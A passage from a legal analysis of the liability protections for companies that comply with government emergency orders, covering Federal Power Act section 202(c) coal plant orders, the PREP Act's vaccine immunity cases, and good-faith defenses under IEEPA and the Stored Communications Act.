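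This is a stricter test than section 707 of the Defense Production Act, which covers acts resulting "directly or indirectly" from compliance. It may also be stricter than the House committee had in mind. The committee described the problem as owners who would not have broken a rule "but for" their compliance with the order. An owner could fit that description even if it could have obeyed in a cleaner but more expensive way, such as by renting extra pollution controls. Courts would have to decide whether the expensive option makes the cheaper one unnecessary, because the text does not settle it. In a genuine emergency, a judge would probably ask what the company could realistically have done in the hours it had.

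The amendment also limits the orders themselves. If an order may conflict with an environmental rule, the department must confine it to the hours necessary to meet the emergency. It must also, "to the maximum extent practicable," keep the order consistent with environmental law and minimize environmental harm. The House committee intended that harm to include damage to public health. The order expires after at most 90 days. The department can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but for each renewal it must consult the federal agency with the relevant environmental expertise. The renewed order must include the conditions that agency considers necessary to reduce the harm. The department can omit a condition that would prevent the order from dealing with the emergency, but it must explain the omission publicly.

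These duties fall on the department, and the company keeps its protection even if the department neglects them. They still affect the company indirectly, because the more narrowly the department drafts an order, the fewer actions the company can describe as necessary to obey it.

Unlike the 2012 bill, the 2015 law has a separate paragraph on orders that turn out to be invalid. If a court later stays, modifies or sets aside an order, the law still protects whatever a party did that was necessary to comply "while the order was in effect". Captain Little had no such protection. The paragraph resembles the protection for invalid orders in section 707, but its timing is clearer because it states that the protected conduct is what came before the court acted. It does not require good faith, so an owner that privately doubts the order is still protected.

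The protection also covers a party that complies voluntarily. The House committee explained that this means a party that receives an order and chooses to follow it, even though it may not be legally bound to. A city-owned utility is a plausible example, since much of the Federal Power Act does not apply to public bodies. The protection does not cover a company that acts without any order. A plant owner that exceeds its permit after a worried telephone call from an official could try to rely on *Eastern*, where informal pressure counted as an order. That argument would be harder to make under section 202(c), which requires the Secretary to determine that an emergency exists and to act "by order".

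### Claims the amendment does not bar

A neighbor who develops asthma while a plant is running above its limits can still sue for negligence or nuisance. Those claims arise under general tort law, and the amendment bars only liability "under such environmental law or regulation". This narrow reading fits the text better than the broader one a company might draw from the Congressional Budget Office, which wrote in its cost estimate that the 2012 bill would preempt state and local "environmental and liability laws." Elsewhere in that estimate, the office described the lost right as a right to compensation under environmental laws.

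The waiver would still help the company a little in the neighbor's lawsuit. Many states let a plaintiff prove negligence by showing that the defendant broke a safety rule. A plaintiff cannot easily do that with a pollution limit if, under federal law, the company did not violate it.

Section 202(c) also does not bar contract claims. An owner preparing to close a plant may have hired a demolition company, promised the site to a buyer or agreed to end its coal deliveries. If an order keeps the plant open, the owner has to rely on its force majeure clauses or on the excuse for government orders in section 264 of the Restatement.

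Other kinds of regulation also remain in force. The amendment does not define "environmental law or regulation", but the House Committee on Energy and Commerce did not intend the phrase to cover the Atomic Energy Act or federal workplace safety law. An owner that keeps exhausted staff on shift to satisfy an order can therefore still face a workplace safety penalty. The amendment also does not excuse a breach of the technical standards that federal regulators impose to keep the grid stable.

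In the same 2015 law, Congress wrote a wider protection into a new section 215A of the Federal Power Act, which covers cyberattacks, physical attacks and other threats to grid security. A company that obeys an order under section 215A is excused for violating the Federal Power Act itself, including the reliability standards, and also receives the environmental waiver of section 202(c), with an exception for gross negligence. Those orders last only 15 days at a time, and the president must first identify the emergency in writing.

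### From heat waves to plant closures

The amendment suits orders like the one California's grid operator requested during a heat wave in September 2020. The operator expected a shortage and wanted certain plants to be allowed to exceed their permit limits. The department agreed, and the Congressional Research Service records no extension. Under such an order, the plant owner knows which limits it may exceed, for how long and on whose instructions, and the conflict ends within days.

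Since May 2025 the department has also used section 202(c) to stop plants from closing. Consumers Energy planned to retire its J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan on May 31, 2025. The state utility regulator and the regional grid operator, the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), had approved the plan. On May 23 the department ordered the company and MISO to keep the plant available. A similar order followed for Constellation Energy's Eddystone plant in Pennsylvania, which burns gas and oil. The owners had not sought these orders, and the grid operators do not appear to have requested them, although PJM, the grid operator for Eddystone, issued a supportive statement afterward. The department later blocked the closure of coal plants in Washington, Indiana, Colorado and Florida.

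DOE has repeatedly renewed the Campbell order. Walton (2026) reports in *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* that DOE issued the seventh order on November 13, 2026. That order runs through February 12, 2027, according to Planet Detroit's *Federal energy officials order Campbell coal plant to keep running through February* (2026). By then the plant will have been under emergency orders for almost 21 months. In 2012 the House committee wrote that it did not intend the amendment to allow "long-term or indefinite noncompliance" with environmental requirements, but the text does not cap the number of renewals.

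The sixth order, the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-39* (2026), shows how the test of necessity works over such a long period. It requires MISO and Consumers to take "all measures necessary" to keep the plant available, and it tells Consumers to follow MISO's instructions about when to run rather than setting fixed hours. MISO must use economic dispatch, which broadly means calling on the cheapest available plants first, so Campbell may run when the region has plenty of power and the plant is competitive. Critics could argue that these are not "hours necessary to meet the emergency". That complaint would be about the department's order, and Consumers could reply that it had no choice about the hours because the order told it to obey MISO.

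The order still requires Consumers to comply with environmental requirements, including monitoring and record-keeping, as far as is feasible in the emergency. Consumers must also pay fees and buy any allowances it needs for its emissions. This is consistent with the statute because a plant can buy allowances while it runs, so complying with the order does not require failing to buy them.

It is less clear whether the protection covers a plant's shutdown after the order ends. The order permits "sufficient time for orderly ramp down" after it concludes, but another paragraph requires the plant to comply with applicable law once the order has expired. If the plant exceeds a limit while shutting down, Consumers could argue that the order allowed for a gradual stop. An opponent would point to Potrero, where the trouble also began after the order had ended. A careful owner would ask the department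 to include the ramp-down in the order's term.

### Backup generators at data centers

In January 2026, before a severe winter storm, Energy Secretary Chris Wright told grid operators that he was prepared to order the use of backup generators. Data centers and other large customers keep these generators, many of them diesel-powered, for their own use in power cuts, and air permits commonly limit how long they can run. Wright wrote that he would act only if generators connected to the grid could not supply enough power, and only for facilities that were not critical. Seven grid operators asked for such orders that winter and received them. Seven more orders in the summer of 2026 required grid operators to direct backup generators to run. According to the Congressional Research Service, it is unclear how much anyone has used the backup generators.

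These orders create a problem that the Mirant cases did not, because the department addresses them to the grid operator, which then calls on the generator's owner. The waiver protects "a party" whose act was necessary to comply with an order, and the order need not name that party. An owner that runs its generators on the grid operator's instruction under a federal order therefore has a good claim to protection. If the grid operator only asks for help, the owner would have to rely on the waiver's words on voluntary compliance. The House committee explained those words by referring to an order "directed to such party", which an opponent could use against an owner the order does not name. A data center company would be wise to obtain a written instruction that identifies its site and cites the federal order.

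Even then, the waiver would cover only the environmental permit. If a generator fails and a customer's systems go down, the customer's claim is in contract, and if exhaust drifts into a neighboring building, the claim is in tort.

### The court challenge, and what it means for companies that obeyed

Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and a group of environmental organizations challenged the first Campbell order in the federal appeals court in Washington. The Department of Energy argued that Congress had defined emergencies broadly and let the Secretary decide how to respond. It called the challengers' proposed limits "nonexistent", according to Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026). Consumers Energy joined the case to protect its right to recover its costs, but did not contest the order.

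The challengers won in the D.C. Circuit on September 11, 2026. In *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy*, Judge Pillard held that the department can use section 202(c) only if it identifies a danger that an electricity shortage will cause substantial harm, and only if the department itself, rather than the states, needs to act at once. She relied partly on the ordinary meaning of "emergency" and partly on the section's position in the Act. The section follows one provision that encourages utilities to coordinate voluntarily and another that allows federal compulsion at the request of a state or utility, which suggested to her that Congress meant it as close to a last resort. She also stressed that states have regulated power plants within their borders for almost a century. The department's reading would have let it choose power sources in any state and override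 years of planning.

The court vacated the order, warning that the department's view "invites frequent federal interventions" (quoted in Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*). The department's own rules also support the challengers. When it adopted them in 1981, it explained that a utility could seek help with an unexpected shortage but "must solve long-term problems itself."

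The department has asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Cedar News' *Energy Department Asks Full Court to Rehear Michigan Coal Case* (2026). A coalition led by West Virginia supports the request, arguing that the ruling weakens the department "at a hard moment for the grid", as Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling* reports. There was no sign of a decision on rehearing as of early December 2026. The court had put other challenges on hold until it decided the Michigan case, and opponents of the Florida order filed theirs in August, as the Environmental Defense Fund's *Petition for Review* (2026) records. Unless the full court or the Supreme Court intervenes, later panels of the same court must follow Pillard's reading, which puts every order based on a planned closure at risk.

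The ruling changes little under environmental law for a company that obeyed. The first Campbell order had expired more than a year before the court struck it down, and Consumers' actions that were necessary to comply with it remain protected. The seventh order was not before the court and remains in effect until a court stays it or sets it aside. Until then, Consumers can rely on the waiver, even though it knows that a court has rejected a very similar order. Refusing to run the plant would violate an order that is still in effect.

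The ruling matters more for claims outside environmental law. Suppose a state utility commission penalized a plant's owner, on grounds of cost, for running a plant the owner had agreed to close. The environmental waiver would not apply, so the owner would have to argue that the federal order preempted the state's rules. That argument is much weaker once a court has held that the department had no power to issue the order. Congress preserved the environmental waiver for orders that courts later set aside, but it did not do the same for preemption. The owner would then be close to Captain Little's position, liable for obeying an instruction that the law did not authorize.

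## A protection against nearly all claims for loss: the PREP Act

The PREP Act, which became law on December 30, 2005, mainly protects those who act voluntarily, whereas sections 707 and 202(c) protect companies that the government has ordered to act. In a pandemic the government needs companies to develop vaccines, warehouses to store them and pharmacists to give them, and it usually has to persuade them. The Secretary of Health and Human Services therefore recommends such activities in a published declaration. The Act does not penalize those who decline, and it gives immunity to those who carry out the activities within the declaration's terms.

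### How a declaration takes effect

The Department of Health and Human Services' *Notice of Declaration Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act* (2026) is a small example. In April 2026 the cruise ship *Hondius* left Argentina to cross the South Atlantic with 147 people aboard. By May 8 the World Health Organization had reported eight confirmed or suspected cases, three of them fatal, of Andes virus, a rodent-borne virus that can also pass between people. The US government brought 18 passengers home. No approved treatment existed. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. issued a declaration for favipiravir, an antiviral that doctors could give under the rules for experimental medicines.

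Under the Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, the Secretary must first determine that a disease or other health threat is a public health emergency, or that there is a credible risk of its becoming one. Kennedy relied on the credible risk. The declaration must then identify the disease, dates, population and geographic area, and state whether protection depends on how people obtain the product. Kennedy recommended favipiravir for people possibly exposed on the ship and their close contacts, provided they took it voluntarily. Protection had no geographic limit and lasted through July 18, 2026, with another month for disposing of leftover stock.

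Under the PREP Act, no federal or state court has jurisdiction to review the Secretary's declaration. A judge can decide whether a claim falls within a declaration, but not whether the Secretary should have issued it. In the Michigan case, by contrast, the D.C. Circuit could ask whether the Energy Department had identified a real emergency. A company is therefore unlikely to lose its protection years later, as Captain Little did, because a court finds that the government misjudged its powers. The Secretary can amend a declaration but cannot remove protection for past uses.

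### Who is immune, and from what

The Congressional Research Service's *The PREP Act and COVID-19, Part 1* (2022) divides the immunity into four elements:

1. The defendant is a covered person.
2. The claim is for a loss.
3. The loss has a causal relationship with the administration or use of a countermeasure.
4. The product is a covered countermeasure.

Covered persons include the United States, manufacturers, distributors, program planners, qualified persons, and the employees and agents of all these. The definitions cover a product's whole supply chain. A company that licenses a patent or sells a component to a vaccine maker counts as a manufacturer, and an airline that carries the vaccine counts as a distributor. Program planners run or advise a program for giving out the product, or provide a place for it, and the department accepts that a private employer can be one. Qualified persons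 are health professionals whom state law allows to prescribe, administer or dispense the product, and any other group the Secretary names.

Covered countermeasures are almost always drugs, biological products such as vaccines, or medical devices. Most need ordinary approval, permission for research use, or an emergency use authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). An emergency use authorization allows a product onto the market before the usual review is complete. Congress added certain respirators in 2020. A rule that visitors must stay six feet apart is none of these, so no declaration can make it a covered countermeasure.

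"Loss" means any type of loss, including death, physical or emotional injury, the fear of injury, and damage to property or business. The loss can result from the product's design, testing, manufacture, labeling, distribution or use. A patient therefore cannot recover from a manufacturer that made a vaccine carelessly or from a nurse who gave the wrong dose. The only exception is a federal claim for willful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury. A separate government program compensates some of the seriously injured.

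The immunity applies to claims under both state and federal law. But a regulator's fine is hard to describe as a claim for loss, and the section, unlike section 707, does not mention penalties. A separate clause of the Act preempts some state regulation. While a declaration is in effect, a state may not enforce a rule about a covered product, or about who may administer it, that differs from or conflicts with a requirement under the Act. This clause can protect a pharmacist from a state licensing rule that would have forbidden an injection, in addition to the pharmacist's immunity from an injured patient's claim.

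Congress was also clearer in the PREP Act than in section 707 about whether a company can avoid a trial, because it made covered persons immune "from suit and liability". In federal suits alleging willful misconduct, a company can appeal immediately if the court rejects its claim of immunity. In state court, it can appeal early only if that state's rules allow it.

### Protection without an order

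Much of the difficulty in *Eastern* and the Tyson cases was in telling an order from encouragement. The PREP Act largely avoids that question because encouragement is enough for immunity. Some of the protection for COVID-19 products depends on a public authority having authorized the activity, but the department's General Counsel argued in October 2020 that following public health guidance, such as that of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), meets this condition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The PREP Act and COVID-19, Part 2* (2025).

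The COVID-19 declaration favors voluntary dealings over compulsion in one respect. A state or local government running a program has immunity only if it obtains its supplies through voluntary means, such as purchase, donation or release from a stockpile. A state that seized vaccines from a private warehouse would not be immune when it gave them out.

Section 707 leaves it uncertain whether a patient injured by one of the ventilators that General Motors built under compulsion could sue. The FDA gave emergency authorizations to ventilators during the pandemic. If one covered GM's model and the machine met the declaration's other terms, the PREP Act would bar a claim that GM had built it negligently, whether GM had volunteered or obeyed an order. But if the government ordered a factory to make a device that the FDA had not cleared in any way, obeying the order would not bring the factory under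 the PREP Act's protection.

The Act is a weaker defense against claims by customers whose orders the factory postponed. The company could argue that the Act covers a car-parts buyer's business loss because the loss has some connection with the "manufacture" of ventilators, but a court would probably find it too remote from any patient's use of a ventilator. Section 707 is a much safer defense to that claim.

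### How the COVID-19 declaration grew

The first COVID-19 declaration was issued on March 10, 2020, and applied retroactively from February 4. It protected activities connected with a federal agreement or a public authority's emergency response. The Department of Health and Human Services' *12th Amendment to Declaration Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act* (2024) records later developments.

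The early amendments added respirators and made clear that products limiting the harm from COVID-19 could also be covered. In August 2020 the department extended protection to routine childhood vaccines, because children were missing them and this could lead to outbreaks of other diseases. It also allowed pharmacists to give these vaccines to children aged 3 to 18 despite contrary state laws. In December it added products sold through private channels and health workers treating patients in other states by telehealth. By March 2021 the people who could give COVID-19 vaccines included dentists, veterinarians, midwives, supervised students, and nurses whose licenses had lapsed within the past five years, mostly on condition that they completed training. Later changes added flu vaccines for adults and COVID-19 treatments given by pharmacists.

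Many PREP Act protections outlasted the federal public health emergency, a separate legal instrument that ended on May 11, 2023. Two days before it ended, the department extended those protections through 2024. In December 2024 it extended them again, through December 31, 2029, because COVID-19 still posed a credible risk of a future emergency. The 2029 date applies to licensed COVID-19 vaccines, approved tests, products with emergency authorization and products connected with federal agreements. It also applies to pharmacists' protection for giving COVID-19 and flu vaccines, but protection for giving routine childhood vaccines generally ended in May 2023. Manufacturers have 12 months after the 2029 date to dispose of their stock.

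Each amendment had a plausible reason, and having more people give vaccines in early 2021 was plainly sensible. The extension to 2029 is harder to justify as an emergency measure. A person who buys a COVID-19 shot at a pharmacy in 2028 will have fewer legal rights than a person who buys most other medicines there. The justification is an emergency that ended five years earlier and might return.

On June 30, 2026, the department announced that it would end the separate declarations that allow emergency authorizations for COVID-19 products. ASHE's *HHS to end emergency authorization for COVID-19 drugs, medical devices* gives the end dates as December 26, 2026, for devices and June 29, 2027, for drugs and biological products. *Kennedy Ends Covid EUA Declarations, but PREP Act Shield Remains* (Kyrylenko, 2026) reports that the PREP Act declaration remains in place. But a product that has only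 an emergency authorization will generally stop being a covered countermeasure when it loses that authorization, so new uses of it will no longer be protected. Licensed vaccines do not depend on emergency authorization and should keep their protection through 2029.

### Nursing homes and the failure to act

The Act applies most clearly when the use of a product causes harm. Many pandemic lawsuits instead alleged that someone had died because a nursing home did too little.

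The leading case, *Maglioli v. Alliance HC Holdings LLC* (2021), arose from the deaths of four residents at two New Jersey nursing homes. Their estates sued in state court, alleging that the homes had negligently failed to protect the residents from COVID-19. The homes moved the cases to federal court, but a federal judge sent them back. On appeal, Judge Porter wrote that there is "no COVID-19 exception to federalism," and the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, upheld the decision to return the cases to state court.

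The homes' main argument was complete preemption. A defendant ordinarily cannot move a case to federal court just because it has a federal defense, but it can if Congress has replaced the state claim with an exclusively federal one. The PREP Act does create an exclusive federal claim, but only for willful misconduct, and the estates had alleged negligence. The homes also argued that they had been acting under federal officers, but that argument failed much as it did for Tyson. Finally, they argued that the cases raised a substantial federal issue. The department had tried to help companies make this argument by stating in its declaration, in the terms of the Supreme Court's test, that such issues existed, but the Third Circuit was not persuaded.

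In *Maglioli*, the Third Circuit decided only which court should hear the cases. The American Health Law Association notes that the Third Circuit left ordinary preemption to the state court, which would have to dismiss any claim that the immunity covers. Boranian (2022), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend drug and device companies, objected that the courts had created a paradox by letting state negligence claims continue outside a federal remedy that Congress had made exclusive. The objection would be powerful if the Third Circuit had held that the homes could be liable.

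Other federal appeals courts, including those in Chicago and San Francisco, also sent nursing home cases back to state court in 2022. The Third Circuit (2024) followed *Maglioli* in a second group of cases against Alliance. It sent back another case despite the defendants' argument that one claim amounted to willful misconduct, though that ruling does not bind later panels. Companies will therefore probably have to argue about PREP Act immunity before state judges, who may disagree about what it covers.

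The Act's text favors the families on the underlying question of immunity in most cases. The immunity covers loss from the "administration to or use by an individual" of a countermeasure, and a home that never obtained masks neither administered nor used them. Public Citizen, a consumer group that supported the estates, argued that the Act does not apply to general neglect of a home's duty to keep residents safe. The Petrie-Flom Center (2021), a health law center at Harvard, warned that the homes' reading would be an "unprecedented expansion" of preemption under the Act, extending it from injuries caused by a product to failures to use one.

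The department has identified one kind of inaction that the Act can cover. Its declaration gives the example of a health worker with a single dose of vaccine and two people who want it. She gives the dose to the more vulnerable person, and the other falls ill. Her decision not to vaccinate the second person is part of her decision to vaccinate the first, so a claim about it relates to the administration of the vaccine. This reasoning seems right, and it matters most when supplies are short. A nursing home that gave its last masks to the staff treating infected residents could make the same argument, but a home that forgot to order masks could not. Neither could a home that put infected and healthy residents in the same room, because a room assignment is not a drug or device.

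The General Counsel examined the non-use of countermeasures in an advisory opinion in January 2021. The Congressional Research Service describes such opinions as nonbinding and only as persuasive as their reasoning. The department has tried to give them more weight by incorporating them into its declaration, which courts cannot review. It is uncertain how well this works, because judges must still apply the words of the Act, and the Secretary can confer only the immunity that the Act allows.

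### Vaccination without consent

Some families have sued because a clinic vaccinated a child after a refusal. An injection without valid consent is ordinarily a battery, but giving these vaccinations is also administering a covered countermeasure.

The parents of a six-year-old boy in Brattleboro, Vermont, told his school that they did not want him to have the COVID-19 vaccine. Workers at a school clinic confused him with another child and vaccinated him despite his protests. In *Politella v. Windham Southeast School District* (2024), the Vermont Supreme Court held that the Act barred the family's state claims against the school and the others involved. Maine's highest court reached a similar result in *Hogan v. Lincoln Medical Partners* (2025), another case about a child vaccinated without a parent's consent.

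The alleged facts are worse in *Happel v. Guilford County Board of Education* (2025), decided by the Supreme Court of North Carolina, because they involve no mistake about the patient. Tanner Smith, a 14-year-old high school football player, went to a school clinic after a cluster of cases on his team. He did not expect the clinic to offer vaccines, told the workers he did not want one, and had no signed consent form. When the workers could not reach his mother, Emily Happel, one told another to "give it to him anyway", according to the family's account in ABC News' *North Carolina justices decide family can sue over unwanted COVID-19 shot*. The family sued the school board and a physicians' organization that helped run the clinic, alleging battery and violations of the state constitution.

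A trial judge dismissed the case. The state's intermediate appeals court unanimously agreed that the defendants were immune, although it called the vaccination "egregious", as Carolina Journal reported. On March 21, 2025, the North Carolina Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of the battery claim but allowed the constitutional claims to continue. Chief Justice Paul Newby read the Act's immunity as covering the kinds of injuries that tort law compensates, but not violations of a family's constitutional rights.

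The two Democrats on the court dissented, and McConnell (2025), another author on the defense lawyers' blog, described the ruling as creating an exception to the Act. Newby's distinction is hard to defend under the statute, which covers "all claims for loss" under federal and state law, because a state constitution is state law. In his favor, every example of loss in the definition is a harm that tort or property law already recognizes, and courts often hesitate to assume that Congress has barred constitutional claims it did not mention.

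The practical effect on companies is small so far. A patient would normally sue a private clinic for battery, and the battery claim failed in North Carolina too. Constitutional claims generally require government action, so Newby's exception threatens a company mainly when it works closely enough with a public body for a court to treat the two alike. A company that runs a clinic in a public school could plausibly be in that position.

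### Does the protection need to be so broad?

Congress judged that companies would not develop and deliver emergency products quickly enough without immunity. This argument is strongest for manufacturers. A vaccine maker may supply a new product to tens of millions of healthy people within months. Some of them will fall ill soon afterward for unrelated reasons, and the cost of defending against their lawsuits could exceed the profit even if the vaccine is safe. In 1976, insurers refused to cover the makers of a swine flu vaccine, and the vaccination program stalled until Congress required injured people to sue the federal government instead.

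The same reasoning supports protection along the supply chain, since a shortage of vials can delay a vaccine as easily as a problem at the main factory can. It also explains why the promise has to be broad and clear at the start. Unlike a company under a binding order, a volunteer can decline if it is unsure of its protection.

The argument is much weaker for nursing homes. They already owed their residents reasonable care, and immunity for neglect would not have produced more masks or vaccines. School clinics are a closer case. Some schools might refuse to host a clinic if a mix-up over one form could lead to a lawsuit, but checking for a parent's signature takes little effort, and fear of liability is a good reason to check.

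Justice Phil Berger, who wrote separately in *Happel*, doubted that Congress should be understood to protect "outright wrongful acts". Carolina Journal's *Split NC Supreme Court permits teen’s forced COVID vaccination suit* reports that he asked whether the immunity should require the vaccine to be lawfully administered. His concern applies most strongly to people who suffer no lasting physical harm. A boy who receives an unwanted vaccine and stays healthy cannot bring the federal claim for willful misconduct, which requires death or serious physical injury. The compensation program also pays only for serious injuries, so outside North Carolina he may have no remedy.

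Few members of Congress probably had a case like this boy's in mind in 2005. But the text they passed covers him, and a judge would struggle to exclude him without putting the rest of the immunity at risk. If the immunity covered only lawful administration, a patient could argue that a careless dose was unlawful too, even though the Act protects against claims of ordinary negligence. An exception limited to missing consent would be easier to apply, although *Politella*, where the clinic confused two children, was partly a case of ordinary carelessness.

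The Secretary can narrow the protection without Congress. The Andes virus declaration covers only the "voluntary administration" of favipiravir, so a nurse who injected a passenger over his objection would have difficulty claiming immunity. The COVID-19 declaration has no such limit for patients. Adding one would give clinics a reason to respect a refusal, and manufacturers would keep their protection for voluntary vaccinations. It could not, however, restore the claims of anyone already vaccinated.

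## Good faith and misconduct: what forfeits protection

The clinic workers who allegedly vaccinated Tanner Smith over his refusal kept their immunity from the battery claim because the PREP Act makes an exception only for willful misconduct that kills or seriously injures someone. Congress set different limits in other emergency laws. From most to least protective, emergency laws state no fault standard, exclude willful misconduct from immunity, exclude gross negligence, or require good faith.

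The ranking is approximate because the standards address different mistakes. Good faith mostly concerns whether a company obeyed an order it should have doubted, while gross negligence mostly concerns whether it carried out a valid order badly. A company that fails one test may therefore pass the other.

### No stated standard

Section 707 of the Defense Production Act protects any act that results "directly or indirectly" from compliance with an order, whatever the company's state of mind. The environmental waiver in section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act does not mention fault either, but it covers only what was "necessary to comply".

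Under both laws, carelessness or a bad motive matters only as evidence of whether the company was complying. A customer can often use the order's text and the dates on the supplier's emails to prove that the supplier used the order as a pretext. A dispute about negligence usually needs expert witnesses, and a dispute about good faith needs testimony on what employees believed. A law with no fault standard is therefore cheaper to apply if the order is precise. If the order is vague, the parties will still argue about care, because they will disagree about what compliance required.

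### Willful misconduct

The PREP Act's definition, in the U.S. Code, has three parts, and an injured person must prove all of them. The defendant must have acted:

1. "intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose";
2. "knowingly without legal or factual justification"; and
3. "in disregard of a known or obvious risk" so great that the harm was highly likely to outweigh the benefit.

Congress added that courts must treat this as a stricter test than recklessness or any form of negligence. The first part, a wrongful purpose, is probably the hardest to prove. For example, a manufacturer might ship vaccine from a batch it knows is contaminated because a late delivery would cost it a bonus. It would know the risk and have no justification, but it would argue that its purpose was to earn the bonus, which is not wrongful in itself. The patient would reply that deceiving the buyer was a wrongful purpose.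 There is almost no case law to settle the argument.

The patient must prove the misconduct and its link to the injury by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in an ordinary civil case, where a claim need only be shown to be more likely true than not.

Two further defenses can defeat the claim. Health workers and program planners who followed the Secretary's guidance have not committed willful misconduct, as long as a health authority was notified of the serious injury or death within seven days of their discovering it. For manufacturers and distributors, conduct that federal drug law regulates does not count as willful misconduct unless the government has brought an enforcement action that ended in a sanction such as a conviction, a civil payment or a recall. The Congressional Research Service describes this as a defense of regulatory compliance, but the text also protects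 a manufacturer that broke the rules if the government never brings an enforcement action.

The procedure is also demanding. The patient must normally apply to the government's compensation program first, and must then sue in the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., wherever the injury happened. The complaint must describe each act of misconduct in detail and come with medical records and a sworn statement from a doctor who did not treat the patient. Discovery, when each side must hand over documents and answer questions, cannot begin until the court has ruled on any motion to dismiss and a higher court has ruled on any appeal by the company. This delay matters because the test depends on purpose and knowledge, and the best evidence of what managers knew is usually in the company's files. The patient must describe the managers' wrongful purpose before seeing those files.

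A three-judge panel, rather than the usual single judge, decides whether a willful misconduct suit under the PREP Act can go to trial. Taylor Rose Sookra, who was 14, died on December 25, 2021, four months after receiving Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. The medical examiner attributed her death to heart failure caused by inflammation of the heart muscle, and listed a COVID-19 infection as a significant condition. Her parents sued in New York in 2023 and later had to transfer the case to Washington. A single judge dismissed their claim against Pfizer in March 2025 because they had not gone through the compensation program. On July 31, 2026, the D.C. Circuit (2026) vacated the dismissal because only a three-judge panel could order it. More than four and a half years after Taylor's death, no court had properly decided whether her parents' claim could go forward. The opinion, available on FindLaw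 as *Sookra v. Pfizer Inc*, mentions only two other willful misconduct suits under the Act.

### Gross negligence

Section 215A of the Federal Power Act protects companies that comply with orders in grid security emergencies, such as cyberattacks, but makes an exception for gross negligence. Its liability provisions do not require a court to dismiss a claim against a company that acted "in a grossly negligent manner" while complying.

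The exception removes the company's protection but does not create a new right to sue, so a regulator or plaintiff must still prove a violation. Congress did not define gross negligence. Courts generally use the term for carelessness far beyond an ordinary mistake but short of intending harm, and much depends on the circumstances. For example, control room operators with ten minutes to act can reasonably skip checks that would be essential if they had more time.

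The Department of Energy's 2018 procedures for these orders, published in the Federal Register, could help a court decide what was reasonable. The department encourages, but does not require, a company to seek immediate clarification if an order is unclear, technically unworkable or in conflict with existing rules. For example, an order might name a substation that closed years ago, and the company might guess which one the department meant. The company will have trouble defending that guess if a phone call would have settled the matter. A gross negligence exception gives companies a reason to raise obvious problems, while leaving honest mistakes made under pressure protected.

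### Good faith in two statutes

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets the president freeze foreign-owned property and block transactions after declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat. Banks carry out many of these orders, and the owners of the money may want to sue the banks. The act's liability clause, in the U.S. Code section *Presidential authorities*, contains two separate protections.

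Under the first protection, compliance is "a full acquittance and discharge for all purposes" of the company's obligation, to the extent that it complied. If a bank owes a depositor $1 million and the government directs it to pay the money to someone else, the payment cancels the debt. The bank does not have to show good faith. The second protection is broader but conditional. Nobody is liable in any court for "anything done or omitted in good faith" in connection with the administration of the Act, or "pursuant to and in reliance on" an instruction under it. *Discharge of obligation by compliance with this part*, a Treasury rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, repeats both protections for companies that transfer Iranian assets. The good-faith clause does not state that a company's belief must be reasonable.

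The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts when telephone, email and internet companies may give customers' records to the government, and lets customers sue over knowing or intentional violations. The U.S. Code (2019) makes "good faith reliance" on a warrant, court order, grand jury subpoena or statutory authorization "a complete defense" to lawsuits and prosecutions under the Act or "any other law". That last phrase is unusually broad because it extends the defense to contract and privacy claims under state law.

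### How closely must a company read the order?

Much of the case law on good faith involves communications companies because they receive so many orders. In 2003, AOL was answering about 1,000 warrants a month. That year, police in Fairfield, Connecticut, asked it to identify the sender of an email that read "The end is near". Some of the recipients were managing a local politician's campaign and feared for their safety. The detectives had filled in a warrant application but had not taken it to a judge.

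In *Freedman v. America Online, Inc* (Ellis, 2004), one detective had signed the warrant form just above the words "Signed (Judge of the Superior Court)", and the line meant for the judge was blank. An AOL investigator concluded that the warrant was valid and sent the records. The police told the recipients that the sender was Clifton Freedman, a candidate for the local school board, and he sued AOL.

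AOL asked the judge to rule that it had acted in good faith. According to Smith (2013) in *Sams v. Yahoo! Inc*, the judge refused because a jury could find it unreasonable to rely on a warrant that was visibly unsigned and only partly completed, even though AOL's employee had made an honest mistake.

Yahoo did better in *Sams* because the documents it received looked valid. In December 2008 a Georgia prosecutor faxed it two grand jury subpoenas, each with the name of the court and the signatures of a judge and a clerk. The customer, Fayelynn Sams, argued that Georgia could not summon an out-of-state company without using a special procedure. Judge Smith did not decide whether she was right, because Yahoo had a defense either way. Under his test, a company has a defense if the order appears valid on its face, with no irregularity that would alert the company to a problem, and the company does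 not actually know that the order is invalid.

A company therefore has to read the order but does not have to research the law behind it. This is sensible because Yahoo could check for a signature in seconds, while no Georgia court had settled the point that Sams raised. The test also lets a company win early. A jury decides what the company knew if the parties dispute it, but a judge can decide whether undisputed conduct was reasonable. Yahoo won before discovery.

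Sams also pointed out that the prosecutor's cover letters had invited Yahoo to send copies "voluntarily" before the deadline. Smith replied that Yahoo had yielded to a claim of legal authority, unlike a company that responds to an investigator's informal request. The informal pressure that counted as an order in *Eastern* would probably not support this defense, except for the few kinds of request that the Act lists.

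A company can also help to create the document it relies on. In August 2014, a Louisiana detective investigating a house fire called Verizon about a suspect, Matthew Alexander, more than eight hours after the owners had put the fire out. The detective said he needed to know where Alexander had been that day, not his current location. Verizon sent him a form for emergencies. He ticked a box indicating a danger of death or serious injury, wrote that someone had set the house on fire "with victims inside", and certified that his answers were true. Verizon sent the records. A state judge later found that no emergency had justified obtaining them without a warrant.

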